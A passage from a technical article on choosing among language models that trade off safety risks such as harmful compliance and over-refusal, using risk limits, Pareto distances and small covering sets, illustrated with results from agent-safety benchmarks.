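where $R_{\text{use}}$ measures lack of usefulness, such as over-refusal. A limit is easier to explain than a weight, and no gain in usefulness can make up for breaking it. It can also reach models that a weighted sum misses. With a limit of 0.6 on the first risk, for example, Z is the best of the three models on the second.

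Choosing the limit still requires some knowledge of the front. In the four-model example, a limit of 0.12 on harmful compliance selects B, which has an over-refusal rate of 0.15. Tightening the limit to 0.10 selects A, which has a rate of 0.40. Few developers would choose 0.10 over 0.12 if they knew how much it would increase over-refusal.

Measured harm rates are also only estimates, so a model may pass the limit by luck, especially if the developer tries many models or settings. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for dealing with this, designed for a single model with many adjustable settings. The developer divides the test cases into two parts and uses the first to find the Pareto-optimal settings and rank them by how comfortably they seem to meet the limits. The developer then tests the settings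 in that order on the second part, and stops at the first one it can't show to be within all the limits. It picks the most useful setting that passed, or none if none passed.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting that passes meets all the limits. Testing the settings in a fixed order makes this guarantee possible without very strict tests. A setting that breaks a limit can pass only if the first such setting in the sequence passes, and that happens with probability at most $\delta$ however many settings follow it. Without a fixed order, the simplest safe approach is to divide $\delta$ among all the settings. The experiments had 6,480 settings and $\delta = 0.1$, so each test would have had to meet a threshold of about 0.000015.

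Those experiments measured speed and accuracy, not harm. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues removed parts of the computation in BERT, an early language model, on five text-classification tasks, aiming to minimise computation while limiting the loss of accuracy. Pareto Testing found settings that needed less computation than those found by the other methods with guarantees. Methods that did not correct for the number of tests broke the limit more than the permitted 10% of the time. The same statistics apply to a harm rate, provided that the test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as later use.

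But a small sample limits what any such method can guarantee. If a model leaks no patient data in forty test conversations, the developer can be 90% confident only that the true rate is below about 5.6%, since a model with that rate would still have a one-in-ten chance of leaking nothing in the test. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 230 conversations without a leak. Pareto Testing also needs some of the conversations to rank the models, unless the developer can rank them another way.

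*Conformal Arbitrage* applies a limit to each request instead of to the choice of model. It combines a helpful model, called the Primary, with a more cautious one, called the Guardian, which can also be a person. The Primary scores a list of possible answers, and the method keeps those whose scores are within a margin $\lambda$ of the top score. If only one answer is left, the user gets it. Otherwise the Guardian chooses from the answers that remain, so a wider margin gives the Guardian more say. Overman and Bayati set the margin with $n$ test requests, using the smallest $\lambda$ for which

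$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average harm in the test, $B$ is the largest possible harm on one request and $\alpha$ is the limit. The expected harm on a new request is then at most $\alpha$, if the new request comes from the same source as the test requests.

They tried this on 3,552 prompts, each with two candidate replies, where people had judged one reply more helpful and the other safer. The Primary was GPT-4.1, instructed to ignore safety, and the Guardian chose the reply that human annotators had labelled less severe. The table shows some of the results. Excess severity is the average amount by which the chosen reply was more severe than the safer one, on a scale from 0 to 3.

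| Policy | More helpful reply chosen | Excess severity | Requests sent to Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| Limit of 0.40 | 39.3% | 0.379 | 51.8% |
| Limit of 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 71.7% |
| Limit of 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 91.8% |
| Guardian only | 15.6% | 0.000 | 100% |

The average severity stayed below every limit. Choosing between the Primary and the Guardian at random would have been up to 3.7 percentage points less helpful at the same severity, so the method had a small advantage. How much a limit reduces helpfulness in general is hard to estimate, because the Primary picked the more helpful of two replies only 51.9% of the time, barely above chance. The Guardian also had human labels that wouldn't exist in real use. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method would need new measures of harm before it could handle free text.

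The difference between the two guarantees matters for serious harms. Pareto Testing limits the chance that the developer's final setting breaks a limit. Conformal Arbitrage keeps only the average within the limit, and that average is also taken over different samples of test requests. With a limit of 0.40, severity averaged 0.379 across repeated trials, with a standard deviation of 0.064, so some trials probably exceeded the limit. Neither guarantee holds if attackers change their methods after the test.

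A limit is better than a spread when people already know which harm matters, can measure it with enough test cases and agree on a maximum, perhaps because the law sets one. It is much less useful for the hospital's problem, because limits on harmful compliance and injected instructions don't restrict leaks. The developer can use both by removing models that exceed a firm limit and keeping a spread of the rest.

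### When the developer deploys only one model

The developer has reason to train several models even though only one will end up in the hospital's service, because the developer doesn't know which one that will be until there is some evidence about the service. By then it may be too late or too expensive to train another.

The four-model example shows roughly how much a developer can gain by waiting to choose a model. Suppose only harmful compliance or only over-refusal will turn out to matter for a service, with equal probability. A developer who trains B alone can expect a risk of 0.135, the average of B's two rates. A developer who keeps A and C, and chooses between them after learning which measure matters, can expect a risk of 0.045. This advantage depends on good evidence, since the wrong choice between A and C has an average risk of 0.375. If the evidence points to the wrong measure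 more than about 27% of the time, the developer would do better to use B regardless.

A developer with several customers may also need several models at once. If a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, B suits a service where 2% of requests are harmful and A suits one where 10% are. No single weighting of the measures would have produced both models. A developer with one customer, a known use and an agreed weighting doesn't have this reason to keep a spread, and can train one model on the weighted sum.

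## How few models can represent all the trade-offs?

How many models a developer must keep depends on the tolerance, the number of measures and the shape of the Pareto front. In the four-model example, the developer needs only B at a tolerance of 0.11, but needs A, B and C at a tolerance of zero.

### How much worse is one model than another?

Wegel and colleagues define the Pareto distance from model $f$ to model $g$ as the largest amount by which $f$ is worse than $g$ on any measure:

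$$d(f,g) = \max_{k} \big(R_k(f) - R_k(g)\big).$$

B's harmful compliance rate is 0.07 higher than A's and its over-refusal rate is 0.25 lower, so $d(B,A) = 0.07$ and $d(A,B) = 0.25$. The distance can also be negative. B beats the dominated model D by 0.08 on one measure and 0.07 on the other, so $d(B,D) = -0.07$.

The distance from model A to model B should be how much a customer who would have chosen A could lose by using B instead, since a developer thinking of dropping A needs to know this. It should ignore anything the customer might gain on the other measure, so the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A.

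A t-cover is a set of Pareto-optimal models that contains, for every available model $g$, a model $f$ with $d(f,g) \le t$. The covering number is the size of the smallest such set. To check a cover, the developer only needs to compare its members with the Pareto-optimal models. Every dominated model is no better on any measure than some Pareto-optimal model, so a member within $t$ of that Pareto-optimal model is also within $t$ of the dominated one.

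If $f$ is at most 0.02 worse than $g$, and $g$ is at most 0.03 worse than $h$, then $f$ is at most 0.05 worse than $h$. A developer can therefore thin a list at a tolerance of 0.02, then thin the result at 0.03, and still have a cover of the original list at 0.05.

Using one tolerance for all measures gives five extra harmful answers in a hundred the same weight as five extra refusals. A developer who would accept a difference of 0.05 in over-refusal but only 0.01 in harmful compliance can multiply the harmful-compliance rates by five before calculating the distances, then use a tolerance of 0.05 for both.

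### The worst case

For $K$ measures with risks between 0 and 1, Wegel and colleagues prove that the covering number is never more than

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{t}\right)^{K-1}.$$

The argument is easiest to follow for a finite list of models, three measures and a tolerance of 0.05. We divide the ranges of the first two measures into 20 intervals each, all of width 0.05, and place each model in one of the resulting 400 cells according to its first two risks. From every cell that contains a model, we keep the model with the lowest risk on the third measure. It is at most 0.05 worse than the others in its cell on each of the first two measures, and no worse on the third. If another model dominates the one we kept, we replace it with a Pareto-optimal model that dominates it, which can only improve the cover. This leaves at most 400 models.

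The exponent is $K-1$ instead of $K$ because the last measure needs no grid. The 1 inside the brackets is there because each measure may need one more interval when the tolerance doesn't divide the range evenly. At a tolerance of 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

| Measures | Cells in the grid | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 21 |
| 3 | 400 | 441 |
| 5 | 160,000 | 194,481 |
| 10 | 512 billion | about 794 billion |

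Halving the tolerance roughly doubles the bound for two measures and multiplies it by about 16 for five. For some fronts, the covering number itself grows at this rate. Wegel and colleagues show that, with $K$ measures and a small tolerance $t$, it is roughly proportional to $1/t^{K-1}$ if the front is smooth and every measure trades off against every other.

The bound is useless for a short list, since a cover chosen from 18 models can't have more than 18 members. It matters to a developer who can tune a model continuously, but even then the front may need far fewer models than the bound allows. For example, a family of models could have a setting $x$ between 0 and 1 and two risks, $x^p$ and $(1-x)^p$. Wegel and colleagues use this family with $p=2$ and $p=4$. With $p=1$, the front is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the smallest cover at a tolerance of 0.05 has ten models. With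 $p=2$ it has seven, and with $p=4$ only two. The cover shrinks because compromises get better as $p$ rises. The model halfway along has both risks at 0.5 when $p=1$, but at 0.0625 when $p=4$, so it is nearly as good as the best model on each measure.

### Covering 18 agent models

Wang and colleagues tested 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. The scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is safer, so each risk is one minus the score. Eleven models are dominated: nine by o3-mini, Llama-3.1-70B by Claude-3-Haiku, and GPT-4o-mini by Qwen-2.5-72B. The table lists the other seven, with the Pareto distances from o3-mini and Nova-Lite to each.

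| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety | Distance from o3-mini | Distance from Nova-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Nova-Lite | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
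| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, Nova-Lite covers every model except Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-nano. Adding those two gives a cover of three, the smallest possible. The closest other model to Llama-3.1-8B is Claude-3-Haiku, which is 0.08 worse on AgentHarm, and the closest to GPT-4.1-nano is Nova-Lite, which falls short by 0.06. The cover must therefore include both Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-nano, and it needs a third model because neither comes close to covering o3-mini. The next table gives the lowest tolerance possible with each number of models.

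| Models | Lowest tolerance | A cover of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | o3-mini |
| 2 | 0.06 | Nova-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B |
| 3 | 0.05 | Nova-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-nano |
| 4 | 0.04 | The same three and o3-mini |
| 5 | 0.03 | All seven except Nova-Lite and GPT-4o |
| 6 | 0.01 | All seven except Nova-Lite |
| 7 | 0 | All seven |

Adding a second model halves the tolerance, and each one after that lowers it by only 0.01 or 0.02. Even the second may not be worth including. Llama-3.1-8B is in the cover only because of its AgentHarm score, which may reflect failed attempts more than caution. If the developer removes it from the list for that reason, Nova-Lite alone covers the rest of the list at a tolerance of 0.06.

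If the developer used a symmetric distance, requiring every model to have a representative within 0.12 of it in both directions on every measure, five models would be necessary instead of one. The set would have to include Llama-3.1-8B because it is so much worse than the others on R-Judge and InjecAgent. Wegel and colleagues argue that there is no reason to use data on such a model if another nearly dominates it. They also find that a cover based on ordinary distance can grow when better compromises become available, because the front gets longer.

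GPT-4o is the only one of the seven models that never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights, for the same reason as Z in the three-model example. Sending 30% of cases to o3-mini and 70% to GPT-4.1-nano would give average scores of 0.844, 0.919 and 0.525, all higher than GPT-4o's, so at least one of those two models has a higher weighted sum than GPT-4o for any choice of weights. Leaving GPT-4o out makes little difference here because Nova-Lite is at most 0.02 worse on every measure.

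These results shouldn't guide anyone's choice of model today. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Wang and colleagues ran each only once per benchmark. Sampling error is also large compared with most of the tolerances in the table. A score of 0.87 on InjecAgent's 300 cases has a standard error of about 0.02, and a score of 0.77 on AgentHarm's 44 tasks could have one as large as 0.06. The models faced the same cases, so the differences between them may be somewhat more precise. Even so, a developer who sets the tolerance at 0.01 or 0.02 will keep extra models mostly because of noise.

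The InjecAgent scores also leave out invalid answers, which some models gave often. If every invalid answer counts as a successful attack, only Llama-3.1-8B, Claude-3-Haiku, o3-mini and Qwen-2.5-72B remain Pareto-optimal, and o3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B cover the list at 0.04. If every invalid answer counts as safe, all seven models remain Pareto-optimal. In both cases, o3-mini alone still covers the list at 0.12.

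### Finding a small cover

The first step is to compare every pair of models and remove the dominated ones. For $M$ models and $K$ measures, this takes at most about $KM^2$ score comparisons, or fewer than a thousand for the 18 agent models.

The second step is harder. Each remaining model covers the models it is at most $t$ worse than, and the developer wants the smallest set of models that together cover every model. This is the set cover problem, and finding the smallest solution is computationally hard in general. With seven models the developer can try all 127 possible sets, but with 40 there are about a trillion.

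With only two measures, the developer can always find the smallest cover by sorting the Pareto-optimal models by their first risk. Each model then covers an unbroken run of the list. Of the models that cover the first one in the list, the developer keeps the one whose run extends furthest, then repeats this step from the first model not yet covered.

For more measures, Wegel and colleagues suggest the standard greedy method. The developer keeps the model that covers the most others, then the model that covers the most of those still uncovered, and so on. This takes about $KP^2$ steps for $P$ Pareto-optimal models. On the 18-model table it finds a smallest cover at every tolerance, but on other lists it may keep more models than necessary.

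There is a limit to how many extra models it can keep. Suppose the smallest cover has $m$ members. Together they cover everything still uncovered, so at least one of them covers at least $1/m$ of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $s$ steps, the number of uncovered models is at most

$$P\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{s} \le P e^{-s/m},$$

which is below one as soon as $s$ exceeds $m \ln P$. For 100 Pareto-optimal models with a smallest cover of five, the greedy method keeps at most 24. Wegel and colleagues consider this logarithmic overhead unimportant, since the amount of data needed to choose among the models depends only on the logarithm of their number. They didn't try it out, though. Their experiments use a tolerance of zero, which means keeping every Pareto-optimal model.

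Another way to get a small set is to pick weights at regular intervals and keep the best model for each. The number of weights then doesn't depend on the shape of the front. In the four-model example, with weights on harmful compliance from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, C is best for seven weights, B for nine and A for five. If each weight required its own training run, the developer would need 21 runs to obtain three models.

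### Ratios instead of differences

A fixed tolerance can be much too loose for rare harms. Suppose one model leaks patient data in 0.1% of conversations and another leaks it in 5%. The rates differ by only 0.049, so a cover at a tolerance of 0.05 might keep just the second model, which leaks fifty times as often.

Ratio covers avoid this by limiting how many times worse a model may be. For a chosen factor $\alpha > 1$, every available model $g$ must have some member $f$ with

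$$R_k(f) \le \alpha R_k(g) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Wegel and colleagues note that other work on approximating Pareto fronts usually takes this approach, and cite *On the approximability of trade-offs and optimal access of web sources* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2000) as one example. A ratio cover with a factor of two would have to include the safer of the two models or another with a leak rate of at most 0.2%.

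The two kinds of cover can require different models. In the four-model example, B is a cover by itself at a tolerance of 0.11. But B complies with 2.4 times as many harmful requests as A and refuses 3.75 times as many harmless ones as C, so it is a ratio cover by itself only if the factor is at least 3.75. With a factor of two, the developer needs A, B and C.

The number of models in a ratio cover also grows exponentially with the number of measures. If every risk lies between 0.001 and 1, ten intervals can cover the range with the top of each at most twice the bottom. The grid argument then gives at most ten models for two measures and 10,000 for five.

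Risks of zero are a problem because any multiple of zero is still zero. If a model has no failures on a benchmark, only another model with no failures can cover it, even though the first model may have avoided failures by luck. A model that truly fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of having no failures in 300 cases. A developer could treat all rates below some small value as equal, or keep the fixed tolerance and set it lower for rare and serious harms.

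### A few models for many measures

Lin and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by aiming for less. They look for a small set of solutions, perhaps five for a hundred objectives, such that each objective has at least one solution that does well on it. Their method, Tchebycheff set scalarisation, extends the Tchebycheff rule from one model to $N$ models trained together:

$$\min_{f_1,\dots,f_N} \max_{k} \lambda_k \Big( \min_{j} R_k(f_j) - z_k \Big).$$

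For each measure $k$, the inner minimum is the lowest risk of any model in the set. The weights and reference values are the same as in the ordinary rule.

This score depends only on the measure on which the set does worst, so a set can have the best possible score even if some of its members are worse than other available models on every measure. Lin and colleagues prove only that at least one best set consists entirely of Pareto-optimal models. They get a stronger result by replacing the maximum and the minimum with smooth approximations. Every model's result on every measure then affects the score, if only slightly, so all the models in a best set are Pareto-optimal as long as every weight is positive. When the models are neural networks, gradient descent may not find a best set, and the guarantee is only that, where training settles, no small change to a model would improve it on all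 measures at once.

The goal of one test was to find a few points such that each of 128 random convex functions was small at one or more of them. The table gives the value of the worst-served function, averaged over 50 runs.

| Method | 5 solutions | 10 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums with random weights | 4.17 | 3.68 |
| Tchebycheff rule with random weights | 3.56 | 2.69 |
| Set scalarisation | 0.49 | 0.20 |
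| Smooth set scalarisation | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Training the solutions together clearly helps on this problem, and so does smoothing. Lin and colleagues also fitted between five and 20 regression models to 1,000 data points, treating the error at each point as a separate objective. The smooth method again had the lowest worst-case error, but with five linear models, a rival method that minimises the average error had a lower average (0.19 compared with 0.47). These problems are much simpler than training language models, and none of them involves harm.

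Every t-cover also meets the few-for-many goal to within $t$, because whichever model has the lowest risk on a given measure, the cover includes a model at most $t$ worse on every measure, including that one. The reverse doesn't hold. Lin and colleagues point out that a set with as many solutions as objectives can have a specialist for each objective. In the four-model example, A and C together meet the few-for-many goal exactly, since A has the lowest rate of harmful compliance and C the lowest rate of over-refusal. But A is 0.25 worse than B on over-refusal and C is 0.23 worse than B on harmful compliance, so the pair is a t-cover only if $t$ is at least 0.23.

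Specialists are enough if each use involves only one of the measures. One example from Lin and colleagues is a few versions of an advertisement for different audiences. Specialists may not be enough for the hospital, because the new harm could depend on several of the old ones. For example, if the target risk were the average of the two rates, B would be 0.06 better than C, the better of the two specialists. A t-cover limits this loss. Whenever the target risk is a weighted average of the benchmark risks, some member of the cover is at most $t$ worse on the target than the best available model.

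## Which trade-offs are proper, and why does a cover favour them?

At a tolerance of 0.05, no smallest cover of the 18 agent models includes Claude-3-Haiku, even though no other model dominates it. Compared with o3-mini, Claude-3-Haiku is 0.04 better on AgentHarm safety and 0.57 worse on R-Judge specificity. Most buyers would accept the small loss for the large gain and choose o3-mini. A Pareto-optimal choice is a proper trade-off if no alternative offers a large gain on one measure for a tiny loss on another. A cover tends to favour proper trade-offs because it can drop any model whose advantages over some other model are all within the tolerance.

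### Geoffrion's definition

Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, proposed the usual definition in a memorandum for RAND, an American research institute, and published it in a journal the next year. For risks, where lower is better, a Pareto-optimal model $f$ is proper if some number $M$ has the following property. For every other model $g$, and every measure $i$ on which $g$ is better than $f$, there is a measure $j$ on which $g$ is worse and

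$$\frac{R_i(f) - R_i(g)}{R_j(g) - R_j(f)} \le M.$$

The numerator is the gain from switching from $f$ to $g$, and the denominator is the loss. A single large enough loss satisfies the condition, so only the largest gain and the largest loss matter. The largest gain divided by the largest loss is the exchange ratio of switching from $f$ to $g$, or $d(f,g)/d(g,f)$ in Pareto distances. The smallest $M$ that works for $f$ is the highest exchange ratio of switching from $f$ to any other model.

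The definition excludes models for which no $M$ is large enough. In an example adapted from Geoffrion, raising a setting $x$ from zero lowers one risk by $x^2$ and raises another by $x^3$. The gain is 10 times the loss at $x = 0.1$ and 100 times the loss at $x = 0.01$. The ratio grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero, so the model at $x = 0$ is improper. An older definition by Kuhn and Tucker does not exclude this model, because it compares only the rates at which the risks change, and both rates are zero at $x = 0$.

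Geoffrion also proved that a model is proper if it minimises a weighted sum of the measures in which every weight is positive. With $K$ measures, $M$ is then at most $K-1$ times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. In the four-model example, moving from the cautious model A to B lowers over-refusal by 0.25 and raises harmful compliance by 0.07, an exchange ratio of about 3.6. A weighted sum selects A only when the weight on harmful compliance is more than about 3.6 times the weight on over-refusal, or about 78% of the total. So a developer who chooses A over B treats a given rise in harmful compliance as at least 3.6 times as bad as the same rise in over-refusal.

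The converse holds when the problem is convex, but not in general. In the three-model example, Model Z's highest exchange ratio is only 1.3, yet no weighted sum selects it.

In a finite list, every Pareto-optimal model is proper, because the highest of finitely many ratios is finite. *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* shows that every Pareto-optimal solution is also proper in linear problems. The size of $M$ is therefore more useful to a developer comparing actual models. *Approximations for Pareto and Proper Pareto solutions and their KKT conditions* (2019) points out that Geoffrion's bound isn't known beforehand and varies between solutions, and studies solutions that are proper for a bound fixed in advance. A developer could also fix a bound in advance, for example by deciding to reject any model with an exchange ratio above 10.

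### Exchange ratios on the agent benchmarks

For each of the seven Pareto-optimal models in the audit by Wang and colleagues, the table shows the alternative with the highest exchange ratio.

| Model given up | Model taken instead | Largest gain | Largest loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nova-Lite | 0.29 (AgentHarm) | 0.02 (InjecAgent) | 14.5 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | o3-mini | 0.57 (R-Judge) | 0.04 (AgentHarm) | 14.25 |
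| Qwen-2.5-72B | Nova-Lite | 0.32 (R-Judge) | 0.04 (InjecAgent) | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | o3-mini | 0.93 (R-Judge) | 0.12 (AgentHarm) | 7.75 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Nova-Lite | 0.34 (AgentHarm) | 0.06 (InjecAgent) | 5.7 |
| Nova-Lite | o3-mini | 0.03 (R-Judge) | 0.01 (InjecAgent) | 3 |
| o3-mini | Nova-Lite | 0.01 (InjecAgent) | 0.03 (R-Judge) | 0.3 |

A limit of 10 would remove GPT-4o and Claude-3-Haiku. Llama-3.1-8B has the most extreme scores of the seven, but its ratio is lower because it has a sizeable lead on AgentHarm.

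The cover at a tolerance of 0.05 drops the three models with the highest ratios but keeps Llama-3.1-8B, because a cover depends only on the loss and every replacement for Llama-3.1-8B would lose more than 0.05. The ratio and the loss are still related, because no gain can exceed 1. If an exchange ratio is above $1/t$, the loss must be below the tolerance $t$, so the other model covers the one given up. At a tolerance of 0.05, this requires a ratio above 20, which none of the seven models reaches. Below that, a high ratio makes it likely, but not certain, that a cover can do without the model.

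Ratios are also unreliable when the loss is small. GPT-4o's lead of 0.02 over Nova-Lite is about the size of the sampling error on InjecAgent. If the true lead were 0.04, the ratio would halve, and if it were zero, Nova-Lite would dominate GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B's lead of 0.12 over o3-mini was measured on 44 tasks, and the ratio would be 15.5 if the true lead were 0.06.

The results also depend on the metric. A model that labelled every record harmless would score 1 on specificity. Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising harmless and unsafe records. On that metric, o3-mini's lead over Llama-3.1-8B on R-Judge shrinks from 0.93 to 0.24. The largest gain from switching is then 0.55, on InjecAgent, and the ratio falls to 4.6.

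### How a cover spreads over a smooth front

A developer who can tune a model continuously has infinitely many Pareto-optimal models to choose from. Wegel and colleagues work out where the members of a smallest cover lie in that case as the tolerance shrinks. The answer depends on the direction of the front, which they describe by its normal vector, an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the front. With two measures, the normal vector has coordinates $n_1$ and $n_2$, and a short step of length $s$ along the front lowers the first risk by $n_2 s$ and raises the second by $n_1 s$. The exchange ratio is therefore $n_2/n_1$ for this step and $n_1/n_2$ for a step in the opposite direction.

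For a part $A$ of the front with covering number $N(t,A)$, their Theorem 1 is

$$\lim_{t \to 0} t^{K-1} N(t,A) = \int_A \beta(\mathbf{n})\, dS, \qquad \beta(\mathbf{n}) = C_K\,\frac{n_1 n_2 \cdots n_K}{(n_1 + \dots + n_K)^{K-1}},$$

where $dS$ is a small piece of the front and $C_K$ depends only on the number of measures. The function $\beta$ is the density of the cover, or how closely its members are packed. If one coordinate of the normal vector is close to zero, the product is small and so is the density. A developer at such a point can greatly improve on that measure at little cost to the others, so the trade-off is nearly improper.

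With two measures, $C_2 = 1$ and the formula follows from a short calculation. A model covers a neighbour on the front unless that neighbour is more than $t$ better on some measure. Where the exchange is 1 to 1, both risks change by about 0.71 per unit of length along the front, so a model there covers a length of $1.41t$ in each direction, or $2.83t$ in total.

At a 10-to-1 exchange, one risk changes ten times as fast as the other. The model covers only about $t$ in the direction in which the fast-changing risk falls. It covers about $10t$ in the other direction, because its neighbours there are much worse on the fast-changing risk and only slightly better on the slow one. The total is about $11t$, nearly four times as much as at a 1-to-1 exchange, so the density is about a quarter as high. The density falls gradually as the exchange gets steeper, to 84% of its 1-to-1 level at 2 to 1, 46%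 at 5 to 1, 26% at 10 to 1 and 3% at 100 to 1.

On a flat piece of front, each model covers a simplex, which is a triangle when there are three measures and a tetrahedron when there are four. A more lopsided exchange makes the simplex larger, so fewer are needed to cover the same area. Triangles that all point the same way must overlap to cover a surface, but any triangle can be stretched into any other without changing the proportion of overlap, so the overlap affects only the constant $C_K$. To extend the result to curved fronts, Wegel and colleagues cut the front into small, nearly flat pieces and cover each one separately.

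The theorem requires the front to be smooth, with every coordinate of the normal vector above some fixed positive number. These conditions exclude improper points, where a coordinate is zero, and fronts on which some measures don't conflict, because such fronts have fewer dimensions. The result holds in the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero, so it doesn't give a density for a list of 18 models.

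The density measures how many models it takes to come within $t$ of every point on a stretch of the front. It doesn't measure how often users will need a trade-off from that stretch, although Wegel and colleagues also use it as a starting weight when choosing a model for a new task.

### The bend and the extremes

Wegel and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the earlier family of models, whose risks at setting $x$ are $x^p$ and $(1-x)^p$. The front bends most sharply in the middle. At $x = 0$ the risks are 0 and 1, and for $p > 1$ that point is improper, because a slight increase in $x$ lowers the second risk by about $px$ and raises the first by only $x^p$. They therefore cut off the ends of the range. In the rest of it, the density of the cover over $x$ is proportional to

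$$\frac{p\,x^{p-1}(1-x)^{p-1}}{x^{p-1} + (1-x)^{p-1}}.$$

Adding this up over $x$ and dividing by the tolerance gives an estimate of the covering number. At a tolerance of 0.05, the estimate is 6.7 for $p=2$, where the smallest cover has seven models, and 1.8 for $p=4$, where it has two. The estimates are close even though the tolerance isn't especially small.

Wegel and colleagues compare the cover with two other ways of spreading models over a front. The first spaces the models evenly, so that every point on the front is within a straight-line distance $t$ of a chosen model. The second keeps the best model for each weight on an even grid. The table shows the results of the formulas for all three methods at $t = 0.01$. The "steep" columns give the share of models at which the developer could lower one risk by more than 10 times the resulting rise in the other.

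| Method | Models, p = 2 | Steep, p = 2 | Models, p = 4 | Steep, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-cover | 33 | 5% | 9 | 21% |
| Even spacing | 81 | 21% | 95 | 82% |
| Grid of weights | 100 | 18% | 100 | 18% |

The cover has about two models on steep stretches with both $p=2$ and $p=4$. Their share of the cover rises only because the cover needs far fewer models at the bend. With $p=4$ and a tolerance of 0.01, one model at $x \approx 0.32$ covers the whole end of the front beyond it. Its risks are about 0.01 and 0.22, so a user who would have chosen the extreme model, with risks of 0 and 1, loses only 0.01 on the first measure.

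Even spacing treats all parts of the front alike, so with $p=4$ it puts most of its models on the two arms that lead to the extremes, which make up most of the front's length. Each model there is hardly better than its neighbour on one measure and clearly worse on the other. A developer might still want even spacing to show users every kind of behaviour available, but many of the models aren't needed to limit what a user could lose.

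The grid of weights is harder to judge. On this Pareto front, the model with the lowest weighted sum lies where the exchange ratio equals the ratio of the weights, so 18% of an even grid falls on exchanges steeper than 10 to 1, whatever the value of $p$. With $p=2$, the models are spread evenly over $x$ and don't concentrate at the bend. Wegel and colleagues say that with $p=4$ the grid still fails to avoid improper trade-offs. Their formulas suggest that it differs only slightly from the cover, with a somewhat smaller share of its models on steep stretches and a larger share only very close to the ends. The grid's main disadvantage here is its size, since it uses 100 sets of weights when nine models would do.

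### The effect of scale

Changing the units of a measure also changes which trade-offs look lopsided. On the agent benchmarks, GPT-4o and Claude-3-Haiku have almost the same highest exchange ratio, at 14.5 and 14.25. If each measure is rescaled to run from the best score among the seven Pareto-optimal models to the worst, the ratios become 19 for GPT-4o and 7 for Claude-3-Haiku. If the best and worst scores among all 18 models are used instead, they become 14 and 10. Both models exceed a limit of 10 in the original units, but only GPT-4o exceeds it after the first rescaling.

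Dominance doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on which of two scores is better. *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest* (2026) finds the same contrast in methods that search for a preferred part of the front. Rescaling leaves a region defined by dominance unchanged but shifts regions defined in other ways, and a user who doesn't know this may get solutions far from what they expected.

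The other ways of spreading models don't fully avoid the difficulty. *UMOEA/D* (2024) reports that evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced models, and that the spacing gets worse when the measures have different ranges. In the same study, differences in scale don't affect methods that maximise hypervolume, the size of the region that the chosen models jointly dominate. But *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) shows that the set with the greatest hypervolume may not best approximate the front.

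The right scale depends on how the benchmark risks relate to the target harm, and the developer doesn't know that relationship. Weak monotonicity holds whether the target risk is a weighted average of the benchmark risks or of their square roots. A tolerance of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.01 in the first case, but the loss can be as large as 0.1 (the square root of 0.01) in the second, where small differences between low risks matter much more than they appear to on the original scale.

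### When a severe harm justifies an extreme trade-off

An extreme trade-off need not be a mistake, even if it is called "improper". Geoffrion's case against improper choices assumes that the decision-maker still wants more of whatever the exchange offers. A hospital already satisfied with its rate of over-refusal might not accept any extra harm to lower it further. Geoffrion's definition also rules out only unbounded ratios. It allows an exchange of 50 to 1, but the cover is only about 6% as dense there as at 1 to 1.

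A developer who considers a harmful answer 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, and expects equally many harmful and harmless requests, wants a model from exactly that part of the front. The cover still contains a model within $t$ of the desired one on each measure. But at a tolerance of 0.01, that model could give one more harmful answer per 100 harmful requests, which the developer considers as bad as 50 more needless refusals per 100 harmless requests.

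One reply is to rescale the harm. If the developer multiplies harmful compliance by 50, which in effect lowers the tolerance for it from 0.01 to 0.0002, a 50-to-1 exchange becomes 1 to 1, and the cover includes many more models from that part of the front. In the example with $p=4$, the cover grows from about nine models to about 39. The developer needs only an estimate of the highest plausible severity, because a cover made for that severity also works for lower ones. Its tolerance is tighter for the harm and no looser for refusals.

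That estimate may still be hard to make. A tight tolerance is also useful only if the benchmark can measure such small differences, and estimating a harm rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.0002 takes about 250,000 test cases. The developer may also be unsure which of several harms is the severe one, and so tighten the tolerance on all of them. With three measures that all trade off smoothly, making every tolerance 50 times as strict multiplies the number of models needed by about 2,500.

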